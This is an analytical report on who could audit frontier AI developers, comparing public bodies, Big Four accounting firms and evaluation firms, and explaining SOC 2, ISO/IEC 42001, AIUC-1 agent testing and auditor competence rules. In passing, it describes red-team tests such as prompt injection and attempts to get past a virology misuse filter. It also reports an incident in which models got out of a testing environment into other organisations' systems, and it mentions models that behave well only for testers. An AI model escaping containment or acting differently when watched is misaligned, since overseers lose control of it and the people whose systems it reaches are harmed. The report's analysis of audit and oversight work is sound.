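1. Ask how critical the audit is. It is critical if failures could badly hurt outsiders, if the risks are poorly understood, if the company's claims are expensive to verify and if the evidence is sensitive. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor whom a public body appoints. Letting the company choose is safe only when people understand the risks well and the test follows a standard procedure.
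2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of audits with little sensitive information favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor whose strengths fit those answers.

The number of companies matters because a public body could examine a few laboratories itself, but not thousands of radio devices or annual reports. When Stein and colleagues estimated how concentrated the AI industry was, they assumed six firms, the same number that signed the White House accord.

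By the same logic, public bodies would run the AI tests that concern critical risks, such as those to national security, and that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors, under public supervision, could examine governance and most security, and run standard black-box benchmarks. Accounting firms would therefore keep the work closest to their present business, while the state would take over most of the work they are least prepared for. For the hypothetical developer with the virology threshold, an accounting firm could check that the named executive signed off, and government scientists would try to get past the filter.

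### Staff, access and slow hiring

Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff if AI remained critical and concentrated in a few companies. They took the number of staff who do comparable work in other industries and scaled it to an AI industry with $25 billion in annual sales.

| Regime | Actual staff | Staff when scaled to the AI industry |
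| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 |

These figures are very rough, as the study acknowledges. Scaling by revenue turns 40 nuclear inspectors into as many as 2,000 AI testers because the nuclear industry is small, and it's hard to see why the need for testers should rise in step with AI companies' revenue. But a simpler calculation also gives a total in the hundreds. Stein and colleagues assume that examining a single threat could take up to 12 people, so separate teams of that size for cyber, biological and chemical threats at each of six companies would come to 216 people.

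Most of the evaluators would have to be technical. At the public bodies that directly examine aircraft and medical devices, 70–90% of the relevant staff are specialists. The evaluators would also need access to models, security systems and facilities, the right to inspect on demand, and security clearances for the most sensitive work. The accord gives no public body such powers.

The nine cases support only limited conclusions, because Stein and colleagues describe who does the auditing and don't measure whether it works. They assume that a regime will be effective if the auditor's strengths suit the industry's risks. Some of their measurements are also crude, such as using the number of news search results to gauge public concern and the length of technical standards to help gauge uncertainty. Aviation is one of their examples of strong public involvement, yet *Frontier AI Auditing* blames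 Boeing's 737 MAX disasters partly on excessive self-certification and deference to the company. A public body can therefore have the legal power to inspect and still leave too much of the inspecting to the manufacturer.

The practical objection to public bodies is that they hire slowly. A government starting from nothing could not have 200 testers at work within two months. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that most governments struggle to recruit and keep enough technical experts and to keep pace with new kinds of model. It also raises the concern that one institution would have too much power, since the government already regulates AI companies and uses their products for national security. Stein and colleagues themselves describe public bodies' resources as inflexible.

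Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have already tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. To help public bodies grow faster, Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts, with contracts agreed in advance, whom the public body could call on when needed. This would ease the hiring problem without letting developers choose their own examiners, but the pool would draw on the same few people that METR and the accounting firms want to hire.

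Another possibility is a body between industry and government. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry standards body to test advanced models before release. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such a body could pay more than the civil service, but the companies it tests would have created it.

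### Six kinds of reviewer compared

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, asked which firms could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Brundage and Homewood helped write both this paper and *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the proposals do not come from rival groups. The paper rates six types of reviewer on five criteria.

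| Criterion | Big Four | AI evaluation firms | Consulting firms | AI audit firms | Security audit firms | Law firms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI expertise | Low | High | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| Risk management expertise | High | Medium | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Compliance review expertise | High | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Public reputation | High | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
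| Handling sensitive information | High | Medium | High | Low | High | Medium |

"AI audit firms" here means small companies such as BABL AI and Holistic AI, which mostly check how businesses use AI and do less work on the underlying models. The scores are the authors' judgements. The paper supports each with a short explanation and some with research on ordinary audits, but nobody gave the firms a common task and compared the results.

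The Big Four score high on everything except AI expertise, where they have "little to no context" on frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR score high on AI expertise but low on compliance reviewing, because as of May 2025 they had never done any. The simplest argument for a joint team is that, on every criterion, at least one of the two types scores high.

The Big Four's overall lead depends on treating the criteria as equally important. If low counts as one point, medium as two and high as three, the Big Four have 13 points and the evaluation firms 11. Counting AI expertise twice brings both to 14. Equal weights are defensible for a compliance review, but in an adequacy review AI expertise surely deserves more than a fifth of the total weight, and skill in checking procedures deserves less.

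Some of the scores now look out of date, especially the evaluation firms' low mark for compliance reviewing. METR has since reviewed Anthropic's risk report and investigated OpenAI's incident on site, and Anthropic wants embedded evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety commitments, which is a form of compliance reviewing. The firms don't yet have years of practice, but "medium" now seems fairer. Their mark for handling sensitive information may also deserve to rise if tests like AVERI's succeed on larger models. Their high mark for reputation has become more debatable, given the attacks on their independence and politics.

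The Big Four's low mark for AI expertise is probably less outdated, since most of their published AI work still concerns ordinary business uses. A published record of finding flaws in frontier evaluations would be a good reason to raise the score. Homewood and colleagues also wondered whether the Big Four would find such a small market attractive, but EY's quick response to the accord suggests that at least one of them does.

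### Why the minimal option is a Big Four firm alone

Homewood and colleagues offer developers three packages. In the most comprehensive, a Big Four firm leads and hires several kinds of specialist. In the middle one, it hires an evaluation firm. In the minimal package, it works alone.

The minimal package supports using accountants as frontier auditors only in narrow circumstances. It is for a company that cares more about keeping costs down than about technical expertise. If such a company can have only one reviewer, the Big Four's strengths in compliance, risk management, reputation and confidentiality outweigh their ignorance of AI. The reviewer also sees only high-level material such as organisation charts, board minutes and public statements, so an evaluation firm would have almost nothing technical to evaluate and would add little.

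The paper also explicitly covers compliance, not adequacy. A developer could therefore fairly cite it to support hiring a Big Four firm to check whether its approval procedure exists, but not to support that firm's opinion that a biological misuse filter works. Homewood and colleagues thought that leading developers could already manage either the minimal or the middle package for a first review, so cost alone is a weak excuse for such a company to leave out the evaluators.

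### Joint teams and blurred accountability

A developer can put a joint team together in three ways, according to Homewood and colleagues:

- It can sign separate contracts with each firm. The evaluators then have their own relationship with the developer and can report to it directly, but somebody has to make sure that nothing falls between the two reviews.
- It can hire a consortium, in which the firms bid and work as a group. The developer has one contract to manage, though its staff may still be unsure who is responsible for what.
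- It can hire one main firm, which subcontracts the others. The lines of responsibility are clearer, and Big Four firms already use outside experts this way. The main firm also gains the most control over what the specialists examine and how their findings appear in the report.

All of these cost more to set up than a single contract. Homewood and colleagues always make a Big Four firm the main firm in the packages they recommend, but their scores don't require that, and they note that Big Four firms occasionally work as subcontractors. An evaluation firm could lead and subcontract the accountants to test records and approvals. It makes sense for the accountants to lead a compliance review. If the main question is whether a safeguard works, putting the evaluators in charge would mean that the person signing the opinion understood the most important evidence.

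The usual objection to joint teams is that they blur accountability. Suppose the virology filter passes the accountants' compliance checks but fails when the evaluators attack it. The accountants, who lead the team, write that the control operated as designed and mention the evaluators' work in an appendix. If someone later gets past the filter, the evaluators can say they gave a warning, the accountants can say they relied on experts, and the developer can say its auditor signed the report.

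*Frontier AI Auditing* addresses this by making the lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, including subcontractors' work, and suggests that leads sign their findings personally. According to the paper, a lead could still be a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. Professional rules also limit when an auditor may rely on an outside expert, but a lead who follows these rules may still be unable to tell which of two disagreeing experts is right. A sensible contract would therefore require the audit report to include the evaluators' main conclusion, in their own words and under their own name, even if the lead auditor disagrees.

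## What audit firms check in AI systems today

In June 2025 none of the Big Four was ready to give complete assurance over an AI model, according to Pragasen Morgan, who leads EY's technology risk work in Britain (Kissin, 2025, *Big Four firms race to develop audits for AI products*). Morgan said that models develop over time and don't always react the same way to the same situation, and that a firm that vouched for one could face large liabilities if the model didn't work as expected.

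The firms have launched many AI services since then, but their signed opinions still mostly concern the procedures around a model. When their staff test how an AI tool behaves, they seem to do it mainly as advisers to the company that owns it, and outsiders get no signed conclusion about the results.

### What the Big Four sell

Firms use the word "assurance" loosely. As advisers, they help a client design its AI policies and controls. In readiness work, they look for gaps that would cause trouble in a later audit and report them only to the client. When they give an independent opinion, they sign a report for other people to rely on. Kissin found that some of the "assurance" on the market was light-touch advice or a check against a single law.

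| Firm | Advice and readiness work | Signed result | Criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte | Governance frameworks, risk assessments, model validation, readiness assessments | SOC reports and certifications | Those of the SOC report or certification |
| EY | Assessments, readiness evaluations, help with compliance | Attestation that data can be traced through a company's systems | Unspecified |
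| KPMG | Risk assessments, model validation, checks on AI changes that affect financial reporting | Attestation reports | SOC, FedRAMP, HITRUST, SWIFT and others |
| PwC | Readiness work, testing and validating clients' AI tools | "AI Risk Report" (US), opinion on AI controls (UK), ISO/IEC 42001 certificate (Canada) | "Leading frameworks" (US), unspecified (UK), ISO/IEC 42001 (Canada) |

PwC has the most distinct AI product that ends in an opinion. In June 2025, its American firm launched "Assurance for AI", which PwC (2025) billed as the first service of its kind. The firm now sells an AI Risk Report, and its staff perform the work under AICPA standards, according to PwC's *Building trust in your AI systems*. Those standards don't define a safe model, so a buyer would have to ask PwC which "leading frameworks" it used as criteria.

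PwC UK followed in July 2025 with formal assurance over AI controls, which it described as distinct from its existing advisory services, including testing and validating AI tools (PwC UK, 2025). Marc Bena, the firm's chief technology officer for audit, had told Kissin that some of that existing work involved checking whether clients' chatbots answered questions accurately and looking for bias. Testing a chatbot's answers was therefore part of PwC's existing work for clients, while the new formal opinion covers controls.

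*KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* (Bramwell, 2025) similarly lists the firm's hands-on statistical testing and model validation separately from its formal attestation. The frameworks KPMG attests against are mostly about security. They include FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services; HITRUST, which began with health data; and SWIFT, which runs the messaging network banks use for payments. None of these was written for frontier models.

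Deloitte and EY are vaguer about what they sign off on. Deloitte (2026) announced expanded "AI Controls and Assurance" services in August, mostly to help companies build governance and prepare for audits. Frank Milano, who leads Deloitte's US assurance business, said the firm assesses what companies' AI "actually does", but the announcement doesn't describe how. EY's policy paper with ACCA divided AI assessments into reviews of governance, compliance and performance, according to Accounting Today's *The three ways to assess AI*. The performance reviews would come closest to testing a model. Elsewhere, EY lists the relevant core skills of assurance staff as documenting processes, testing internal controls and verifying evidence.

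Many auditors will encounter AI when they audit a client's accounts. In its October 2026 guidance, the AICPA tells them to find out early how far the client relies on AI in its financial reporting and to distinguish AI from standard automation, as Bacudo reported. Auditors who do this well will learn something about AI, but mainly how it can cause errors in the accounts.

### A SOC 2 examination

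The developer with the virology threshold could easily need a SOC 2 report. Suppose a hospital wants to use its chatbot and asks for proof that patients' data will be safe. The examination would go roughly like this:

1. The developer chooses which service the report will cover and which categories of criteria apply. Security is compulsory. Availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity are optional.
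2. Its managers write a description of the system, including the software, staff, data and controls. They also state in writing that the controls met the criteria.
3. The accountants check whether the description is fair and whether the controls, as designed, could meet the criteria. A Type 1 report stops here and applies to a single date.
4. For a Type 2 report, the accountants test whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months. If 180 employees left during that time, they might pick 25 and compare each person's last day with the time when the developer closed their accounts.
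5. The accountants sign the report. Two late account closures would appear in it as exceptions but probably wouldn't make the opinion unfavourable.

The accountants treat the model as part of a computer system and check who can get into that system, who can change it and what happens when it breaks. They can do this without anyone entering a prompt into the chatbot. The checks are useful to the hospital, and they also have some bearing on frontier risk, because a thief who wants a model's weights may get in through an account that should have been closed.

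Processing integrity is the category closest to the quality of a model's answers, since it concerns whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. Accountants can apply it to a payroll system, where the right output is known, but would struggle to apply it to a chatbot that gives a different answer each time.

The AICPA is revising its SOC 2 trust services criteria and is taking comments on the draft until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). A separate draft would update the criteria for the system description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). If a frontier developer appoints an accountant by the end of December, the accountant would therefore start with the existing criteria.

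### An ISO/IEC 42001 certification audit

To get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a developer first has to set up an AI management system: a policy, a method for assessing risks and effects on people, named owners, internal audits and regular reviews by management. It also writes a document explaining which of the standard's 38 controls it applies and why it has left any out. Then it hires a certification body, which audits the management system in two stages.

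According to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, auditors spend one or two days on Stage 1, mostly reviewing documents but also meeting the people who own the system. They report areas of concern, and the company has time to fix them before Stage 2, which typically follows 4 to 12 weeks later. If more than six months pass, the auditors may have to repeat Stage 1.

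In Stage 2, the auditors test whether the company manages its AI risks as its documents describe. At the virology developer, they might pick a recent release, ask for the record of the capability test and interview the executive who approved the release. If they find a serious failure to meet the standard, the developer must correct it before getting a certificate. The certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return each year for a smaller surveillance audit and carry out a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires.

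The developer could pass all of this with a poor virology test. The standard requires the developer to assess risks by a consistent method, but the developer sets the level of risk it will accept. An auditor who knew some virology might well ask why half the problems was the right threshold, and a good answer would strengthen the audit evidence. But the standard has no dangerous-capability threshold to compare it with. Such an audit is close to a compliance review, with some questions about whether the developer's decision process is sensible.

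More accounting firms are offering the certificate. PwC's Canadian firm added it in February 2026 and described itself as the first of the Big Four to do so (Consulting.ca, *PwC Canada launches new AI governance certification solution*, 2026). Aprio, a smaller American firm, won accreditation in July (O'Bannon, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, 2026).

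### SOC 2 combined with tests of AI agents

The joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC comes closest to examining what an AI system does. The two organisations describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of "business risk" from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) presents it to accountants as a way to choose AI tools. The review is meant for companies deciding whether to buy an agent, whose worries include leaked data and wrong answers.

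Alongside the SOC 2 examination, the offering uses AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for agents, which has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. Details of the combination may change during the AICPA's pilot, but there is already an established process for auditing against AIUC-1 alone. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) and Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* describe this process from the auditor's side, and Schellman says it usually takes four to eight weeks.

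| Step | Who does it | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | The client and the auditor | They choose the agent and settle what evidence the audit needs |
| Gap review | AIUC, or the auditor in Sensiba's account | Staff collect policies and technical documents, and the client fixes what is missing |
| Technical tests | AIUC | Testers try to make the agent invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools, produce harmful text or obey instructions hidden in what it reads (prompt injection) |
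| Audit | An accredited auditor | Auditors compare the evidence with the standard and write a report |
| Certificate | AIUC | AIUC issues the certificate on the basis of the report |
| Retests | AIUC | Testers repeat the technical tests every quarter between annual audits |

According to Sensiba, AIUC-1 auditors review production code, configuration and logs as well as documents. AIUC runs the adversarial tests itself. BSI, the British standards organisation, describes its part in AIUC-1 as an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

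Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has written about compliance certificates for years, raises several doubts in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the client can choose what to submit and with which tools. AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance that depends on it. AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would bear losses on the agents it certifies. That is a fair reply for insured losses, but it is much weaker for a catastrophe, which would cost far more than any policy pays.

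Zeltser's most relevant criticism for frontier AI is that a client can meet some of AIUC-1's safety and society requirements with documents alone. Schellman describes the society area as guardrails against cyber exploitation, misuse and threats to national security, and CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes its controls as guardrails that a company can either implement or document. The safety and society areas are the parts of AIUC-1 closest to frontier risk, so a buyer has reason to ask whether anyone tested them.

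### KPMG's certificate and its 900 tests

KPMG had one of its own agents certified under AIUC-1 in 2026. It announced the certificate on 27 August and said it was the first Big Four firm to have one (KPMG, 2026). It already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from November 2025.

The agent is aIQ Capture, which interviews KPMG professionals by voice and turns what they know into material that colleagues can use in client work, according to CFO Dive. It went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for hallucinations (invented facts), conversations in high-risk domains, content safety and prompt injection. KPMG doesn't define "high-risk domains", though in a business tool the phrase probably means subjects such as medical or legal advice. Aisha Tahirkheli, a KPMG principal who oversees responsible AI in the firm's US operations, told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or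 major vulnerabilities.

Under the AIUC-1 procedure, AIUC would have run those tests and a separate auditor would have reviewed the rest of the evidence. KPMG's announcement doesn't name the auditor. KPMG was the client, so the certificate is evidence that the firm can get an agent ready for inspection, but not that its auditors can inspect another company's agent.

Nine hundred tests may be enough for an internal interviewing tool. But even if the agent passed every one, and the tests were a random sample of everything people might try on it, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 in 300, because an agent with that rate would pass 900 tests in a row about 5% of the time. At that rate, someone who tried 1,000 times would get through about three times. A KPMG consultant has little reason to try that often on an interviewing tool, but someone trying to get past a biological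 misuse filter has reason to, and would concentrate on the most promising methods instead of picking them at random.

The certificate also covers only one agent, in the setting where AIUC tested it. It does not cover KPMG's other AI tools or other uses of the underlying model. None of the tests KPMG listed measured whether the model could help someone build a weapon or would resist being shut down, though an interviewing tool has little need for such tests. Tahirkheli told CFO Dive that certification "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks" and that KPMG would need to keep monitoring and testing.

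### What OpenAI and Anthropic hold

Frontier developers already buy a fair amount of this work. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly list their certificates and reports, mainly for business customers who have to check their suppliers.

| Developer | Report or certificate | Issuer | Scope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type 2, July 2025 to June 2026 | An auditor that its public pages don't name | Security, availability, confidentiality and privacy for business products |
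| OpenAI | ISO/IEC 27001, 27017, 27018 and 27701 | Not named | Management of information security and privacy for business products |
| OpenAI | PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard | Not named | Parts of ChatGPT that handle payments |
| OpenAI | FedRAMP Low and Moderate; TX-RAMP Level 2 | US federal and Texas programmes | Government versions of ChatGPT and the API |
| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 42001, first issued by January 2025 | Schellman | AI management system |
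| Anthropic | ISO/IEC 27001 | Not named | Information security for commercial products |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 | Not named | Commercial products |
| Anthropic | TX-RAMP Level 2 | Texas programme | Claude for Enterprise |

OpenAI's entries come from its *Trust Portal* and *Product compliance status* (2026). The second page lists eight business products and two government ones, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the API (which lets other companies build on OpenAI's models) and the coding assistant Codex. Neither page lists an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI's SOC 2 report also leaves out processing integrity.

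Anthropic lists the credentials for its commercial products on its support site. The Texas certificate covers the managed version of Claude that organisations buy for their staff, according to TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026). Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), a public registry entry dated 21 October 2025, includes the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Schellman, whose chief executive complained about the accord's lack of entry requirements, issued the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It would be an obvious candidate if Anthropic wanted an auditor that already knew the company.

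No certificate or report on either list has a published scope that covers dangerous-capability evaluations, loss of control or the internal use of unreleased models. The full SOC 2 reports, which customers can request, may well describe controls that also help protect model weights, but the stated subject is the security and privacy of products that customers buy.

Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate comes closest to covering capability evaluations. Anthropic (2025) described the certified system as including "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" and mentioned its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as existing work that the certification builds on. Schellman, the certifier, could therefore have confirmed that Anthropic has a process for testing its models without judging whether any particular test was hard enough.

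The gap around internal use has already mattered. When Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had got out of a testing environment and into other organisations' systems, it had held the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for at least 18 months. The incident shows that a developer with a certified AI management system can still misconfigure a dangerous test. That doesn't mean Schellman did poor work, since a management certificate doesn't guarantee that no test will go wrong.

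AIUC-1 could in principle cover some internal use. KPMG's agent is an internal tool, so a frontier developer could ask AIUC to test the coding agent that its own engineers use. The tests for unsafe tool use would be relevant, but they check whether someone can trick the agent into doing harm. A loss-of-control assessment also has to consider whether the model would do harm without being tricked, perhaps while behaving well for the testers.

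### What staff learn from this work

SOC 2 assessors learn how to find out how a technology company runs in practice. After a few years, they know which logs exist, who can alter them and what a suspiciously tidy record looks like. These skills apply directly to checking who can copy a model's weights. ISO/IEC 42001 auditors also practise tracing a decision through an organisation and asking people difficult questions about it, which would help them assess a developer's release process.

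Neither teaches anyone to judge a capability test. The AICPA's October 2026 virtual school on SOC reports suggests that training doesn't fill the gap either. The two-day course was worth 12 credits and covered planning, carrying out and reporting on an engagement.

AIUC-1 looks like the best training for auditors, but AIUC's testers attack the agents and so get most of the practice in finding weaknesses, while the auditors read the results. Reading many sets of results presumably makes auditors better at noticing when testing was too limited, which would be of some use in a frontier audit. Sensiba, which became a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor in November (Sensiba, 2026), may gain this experience sooner than the Big Four if those firms don't become auditors under the scheme.

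The Big Four's best candidates for frontier work are probably the staff who validate models and test chatbots for clients, because they at least handle AI systems directly. They would still have a lot to learn. A chatbot test usually measures how well the tool performs in normal use, often against known answers. A dangerous-capability test looks for the most the model can do, and testers may have no known answers to compare against. A firm could start teaching these staff the skills they lack by lending them to an evaluation organisation for six months, or by hiring evaluators to train them on open models, which they can test without a developer's permission. Practice on the strongest models is harder to arrange because, as the Journal of Accountancy observed, AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software.

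## What AICPA and ISO rules require an auditor to know

AICPA and ISO rules require auditors to be competent in the subject they give an opinion on, and mostly leave the firm to decide whether its people are. Neither body requires auditors to have practised on an AI model, frontier or otherwise.

### The accountant's licence

In the United States, state boards license certified public accountants (CPAs), and in general only a licensed firm may issue a report under the AICPA's attestation standards. Candidates need a degree and a year or two of supervised experience, and they must pass a four-part exam. Everyone takes the parts on auditing and attestation, financial accounting, and tax and regulation, then chooses business analysis, tax planning, or information systems and controls as the fourth. The last option covers IT security and SOC reports, so a newly licensed CPA may know a fair amount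 about security audits, but no part of the exam requires candidates to test an AI model.

Licensed accountants must also keep studying, typically for about 40 hours a year, but they largely choose their own subjects. The Florida Senate bill *CS for SB 364* (2026) gives the purpose of regulating accountants as assuring their "minimum competence". A CPA who has spent 20 years on tax returns meets that minimum as fully as one who has spent them on security reports. Licensing rules leave matching people to jobs to the attestation standards.

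### Competence in the subject matter

Those standards come in layers, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* (2026). AT-C 105 applies to every engagement. The 200 series covers each type of service, and includes AT-C 205 for the usual examination, in which a company makes a claim and the accountant tests it. The 300 series adds requirements for particular subjects, such as financial forecasts and compliance with laws. It has no section on AI, so an accountant examining a frontier developer would work from AT-C 105 and the 200 series. The AICPA's proposed revision would add two sections on sustainability and none on AI. If adopted, it will apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029.

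Under AT-C 105, the partner in charge must be satisfied that the team and any outside specialists collectively have the right competence, including knowledge of the subject matter. A team of five accountants and one biologist could therefore qualify for a job that none of them could do alone.

How much biology the accountants need to know depends on what the developer claims. If the developer claims only that it followed its own virology testing procedure, the accountants need to understand the company's procedures and records. If it claims that the test would reveal whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, the audit team also needs people who know virology and people who know how to get the best performance out of a model.

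The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects accountants who audit listed companies, and its older standard for them, *QC Section 40*, makes the same distinction in a financial setting. Someone in charge of examining a company's internal controls needs to know how to evaluate controls, while someone in charge of examining investment performance figures needs to understand investment performance.

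A firm without the expertise can comply by agreeing to audit only the narrower claim. The rule should work this way, but it gives the firm and a developer in a hurry the same reason to prefer a narrow audit.

Outside the United States, the main standard is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB)'s *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)*. Countries can adopt it as their own, as New Zealand did with XRB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (New Zealand) 3000 (Revised)* (2014). The AICPA based its own general sections on the international standard, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued* (2016), so the two sets of rules are similar.

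ISAE 3000, the international standard, requires the partner personally to have enough competence in the subject matter, and in how to measure it, to accept responsibility for the conclusion. A partner who knew nothing about model testing couldn't make up for it by hiring a skilled team. The AICPA's wording puts more weight on what the team knows collectively.

In either system, the partner is the first to judge whether the competence is sufficient, and may record little of the reasoning. In its response to the AICPA's proposed revision, *Response Template for Exposure Draft of Proposed SSAE* (2026), RSM, an accounting firm with nearly 18,000 staff, asked how fully partners would have to document the basis for certain determinations. It reported that current practice often relies on a yes/no sign-off, supported by a review of the file and discussions with the team. RSM identified the determinations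 only by paragraph number, so competence may not be one of them. If it is, a peer reviewer might find the partner's sign-off but not the reasons for trusting the team.

### How an accountant may rely on an expert

Accountants regularly use experts to value buildings or estimate pension costs, and the attestation standards let them do the same for other subjects. Under AT-C 205, the process has five steps:

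1. Assess the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity. In its rules for financial audits, AICPA's *SAS No. 146* suggests looking at the expert's earlier work, qualifications, licences and publications, and talking to people who know the work. Nobody licenses model evaluators, so published evaluations would probably be the best evidence for a METR researcher.
2. Understand the expert's field well enough to decide what the expert should do and to evaluate the result. The AICPA's wording is "a sufficient understanding of the field of expertise", as reproduced in Unified Compliance's *Engage subject matter experts when the auditor requires additional expertise*, an entry in a compliance database.
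3. Agree the task with the expert, including its scope, who does what, how the expert will report and what must stay confidential.
4. Judge whether the work is adequate. The accountant checks that the findings are reasonable and fit the other evidence, that the methods and assumptions make sense, and that any important source data are complete and accurate.
5. Take sole responsibility for the conclusion. The accountant can't defend a wrong opinion by pointing out that the expert was wrong too.

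The AICPA's guide to SOC 2 examinations has the same first steps, according to Unified Compliance's *Review the subject matter expert's findings*. One of the guide's examples of a useful specialist is someone who knows an unusual operating system, a subject much closer to an IT auditor's own knowledge than virology is.

Accountants who use an expert's work don't have to be able to do the expert's job. An accountant who hires a property valuer, for example, knows that valuers look at recent sales of similar buildings, can check the sale prices, and can ask why the valuer left out a cheaper building nearby. The accountant has probably seen dozens of valuations and has some idea of what a bad one looks like. But very few accountants have been involved in even one dangerous-capability evaluation, and the people who run these evaluations have not agreed on how much testing is enough.

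Under the AICPA's guidance for financial audits, an auditor may need to check an expert's work more closely if the work involves subjective and complex judgements, if the auditor hasn't used the expert before, if the expert carries out a central part of the audit instead of advising on one point, or if the expert is outside the firm's own quality system. All four conditions would probably apply to an accounting firm that hired an evaluation organisation for its first frontier AI audit. The guidance therefore suggests that the firm should check the expert's work most closely in this engagement, although its accountants would be least able to do so here.

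A firm could avoid the last problem by employing the evaluator, who would then work under the firm's quality rules. It might also classify a machine-learning researcher it employs as an auditor. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, does this for people with special IT skills in its rules for government audits, so they don't go through the checks for outside specialists. But the partner would still have to direct and review the researcher's work, and would need much the same knowledge to do it well.

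The fifth step creates a difficulty for joint teams. Under AT-C 205, an accountant who gives a clean opinion (a favourable one without reservations) must not mention the specialist's work in the report, so that readers don't think the accountant has handed over some of the responsibility. As a result, evaluators who disagree with the accountant can't state their conclusion under their own name in a clean AICPA opinion. They would need a separate report and a contract that lets them deliver it to the board committee. ISAE 3000 allows a reference to the expert as long as the wording doesn't suggest that the accountant is any less responsible.

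The AICPA's proposed revision would add requirements for accountants who use the work of a specialist hired by the company they are examining, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026). If the developer paid a biosecurity consultancy to write its virology problems, for example, the accountant would have to assess the consultancy's work and might need another specialist to help.

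For independence purposes, an outside expert is not part of the accountant's team. Mullins reported in *PEEC adopts revised definition of 'attest engagement team'* that the AICPA had made this exclusion explicit for engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026, in time for the accord's auditors. AICPA's *Revised Definition of Attest Engagement Team* (2026) describes this as a clarification that doesn't change how the existing definition applies. The accountant therefore has to assess an outside evaluator's objectivity separately, under the first step. IAASB (2026), which amends the international rules for financial audits, similarly tells auditors to consider whether their ethics code has its own provisions on using experts.

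### What certification bodies must show

Certification bodies follow different rules. The basic standard is ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certification of every kind of management system, from food safety to information security. It requires a certification body to write down what its auditors need to know for each type of system and technical area, check each auditor against that list, and keep monitoring them, partly by watching them at work.

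As with accountants, the audit team as a whole must have the required competence. If the auditors lack some of it, the certification body can add a technical expert. The expert may not act as an auditor, and an auditor must accompany them. Someone who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate.

ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) gives as a reason for specific competence criteria that the certification market is new. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), a summary by Estonia's standards body, names ethics, data quality, risk and transparency as areas where AI raises unusual problems.

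The final draft (ISO, 2025) separates generic from specific technical competence. It also has clauses on how auditors demonstrate their knowledge and experience, and on the use of outside technical experts. In practice, an auditor needs to know the ISO/IEC 42001 requirements, how organisations build and maintain AI systems, where the data come from, how the systems can fail, and how to assess their effects on people.

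The specific knowledge an auditor needs depends on the client. Auditing a hospital that uses AI to read scans requires different knowledge from auditing a bank with a chatbot. If the client is a frontier developer, a certification body could reasonably decide that the audit team needs someone who understands dangerous-capability tests. It could also decide that a good knowledge of language models is enough, which is cheaper and fits the certificate, since that covers the management system and not the tests.

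ISO published the competence standard on 7 July 2025, according to the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, after the first ISO/IEC 42001 certificates had been issued. Anthropic had held its certificate for about six months by then. A draft of the standard was already available, so the early auditors had some guidance.

The main accreditation body in the United States is the ANSI National Accreditation Board, and its British counterpart is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. Their assessors visit the certification body's offices, read a sample of its files, including evidence of its auditors' competence, and watch some of its audits. They can use ISO/IEC 42006 as the criteria. Accreditation is voluntary, though, and a firm without it can still sell what it calls an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so buyers have to look for the accreditation body's mark.

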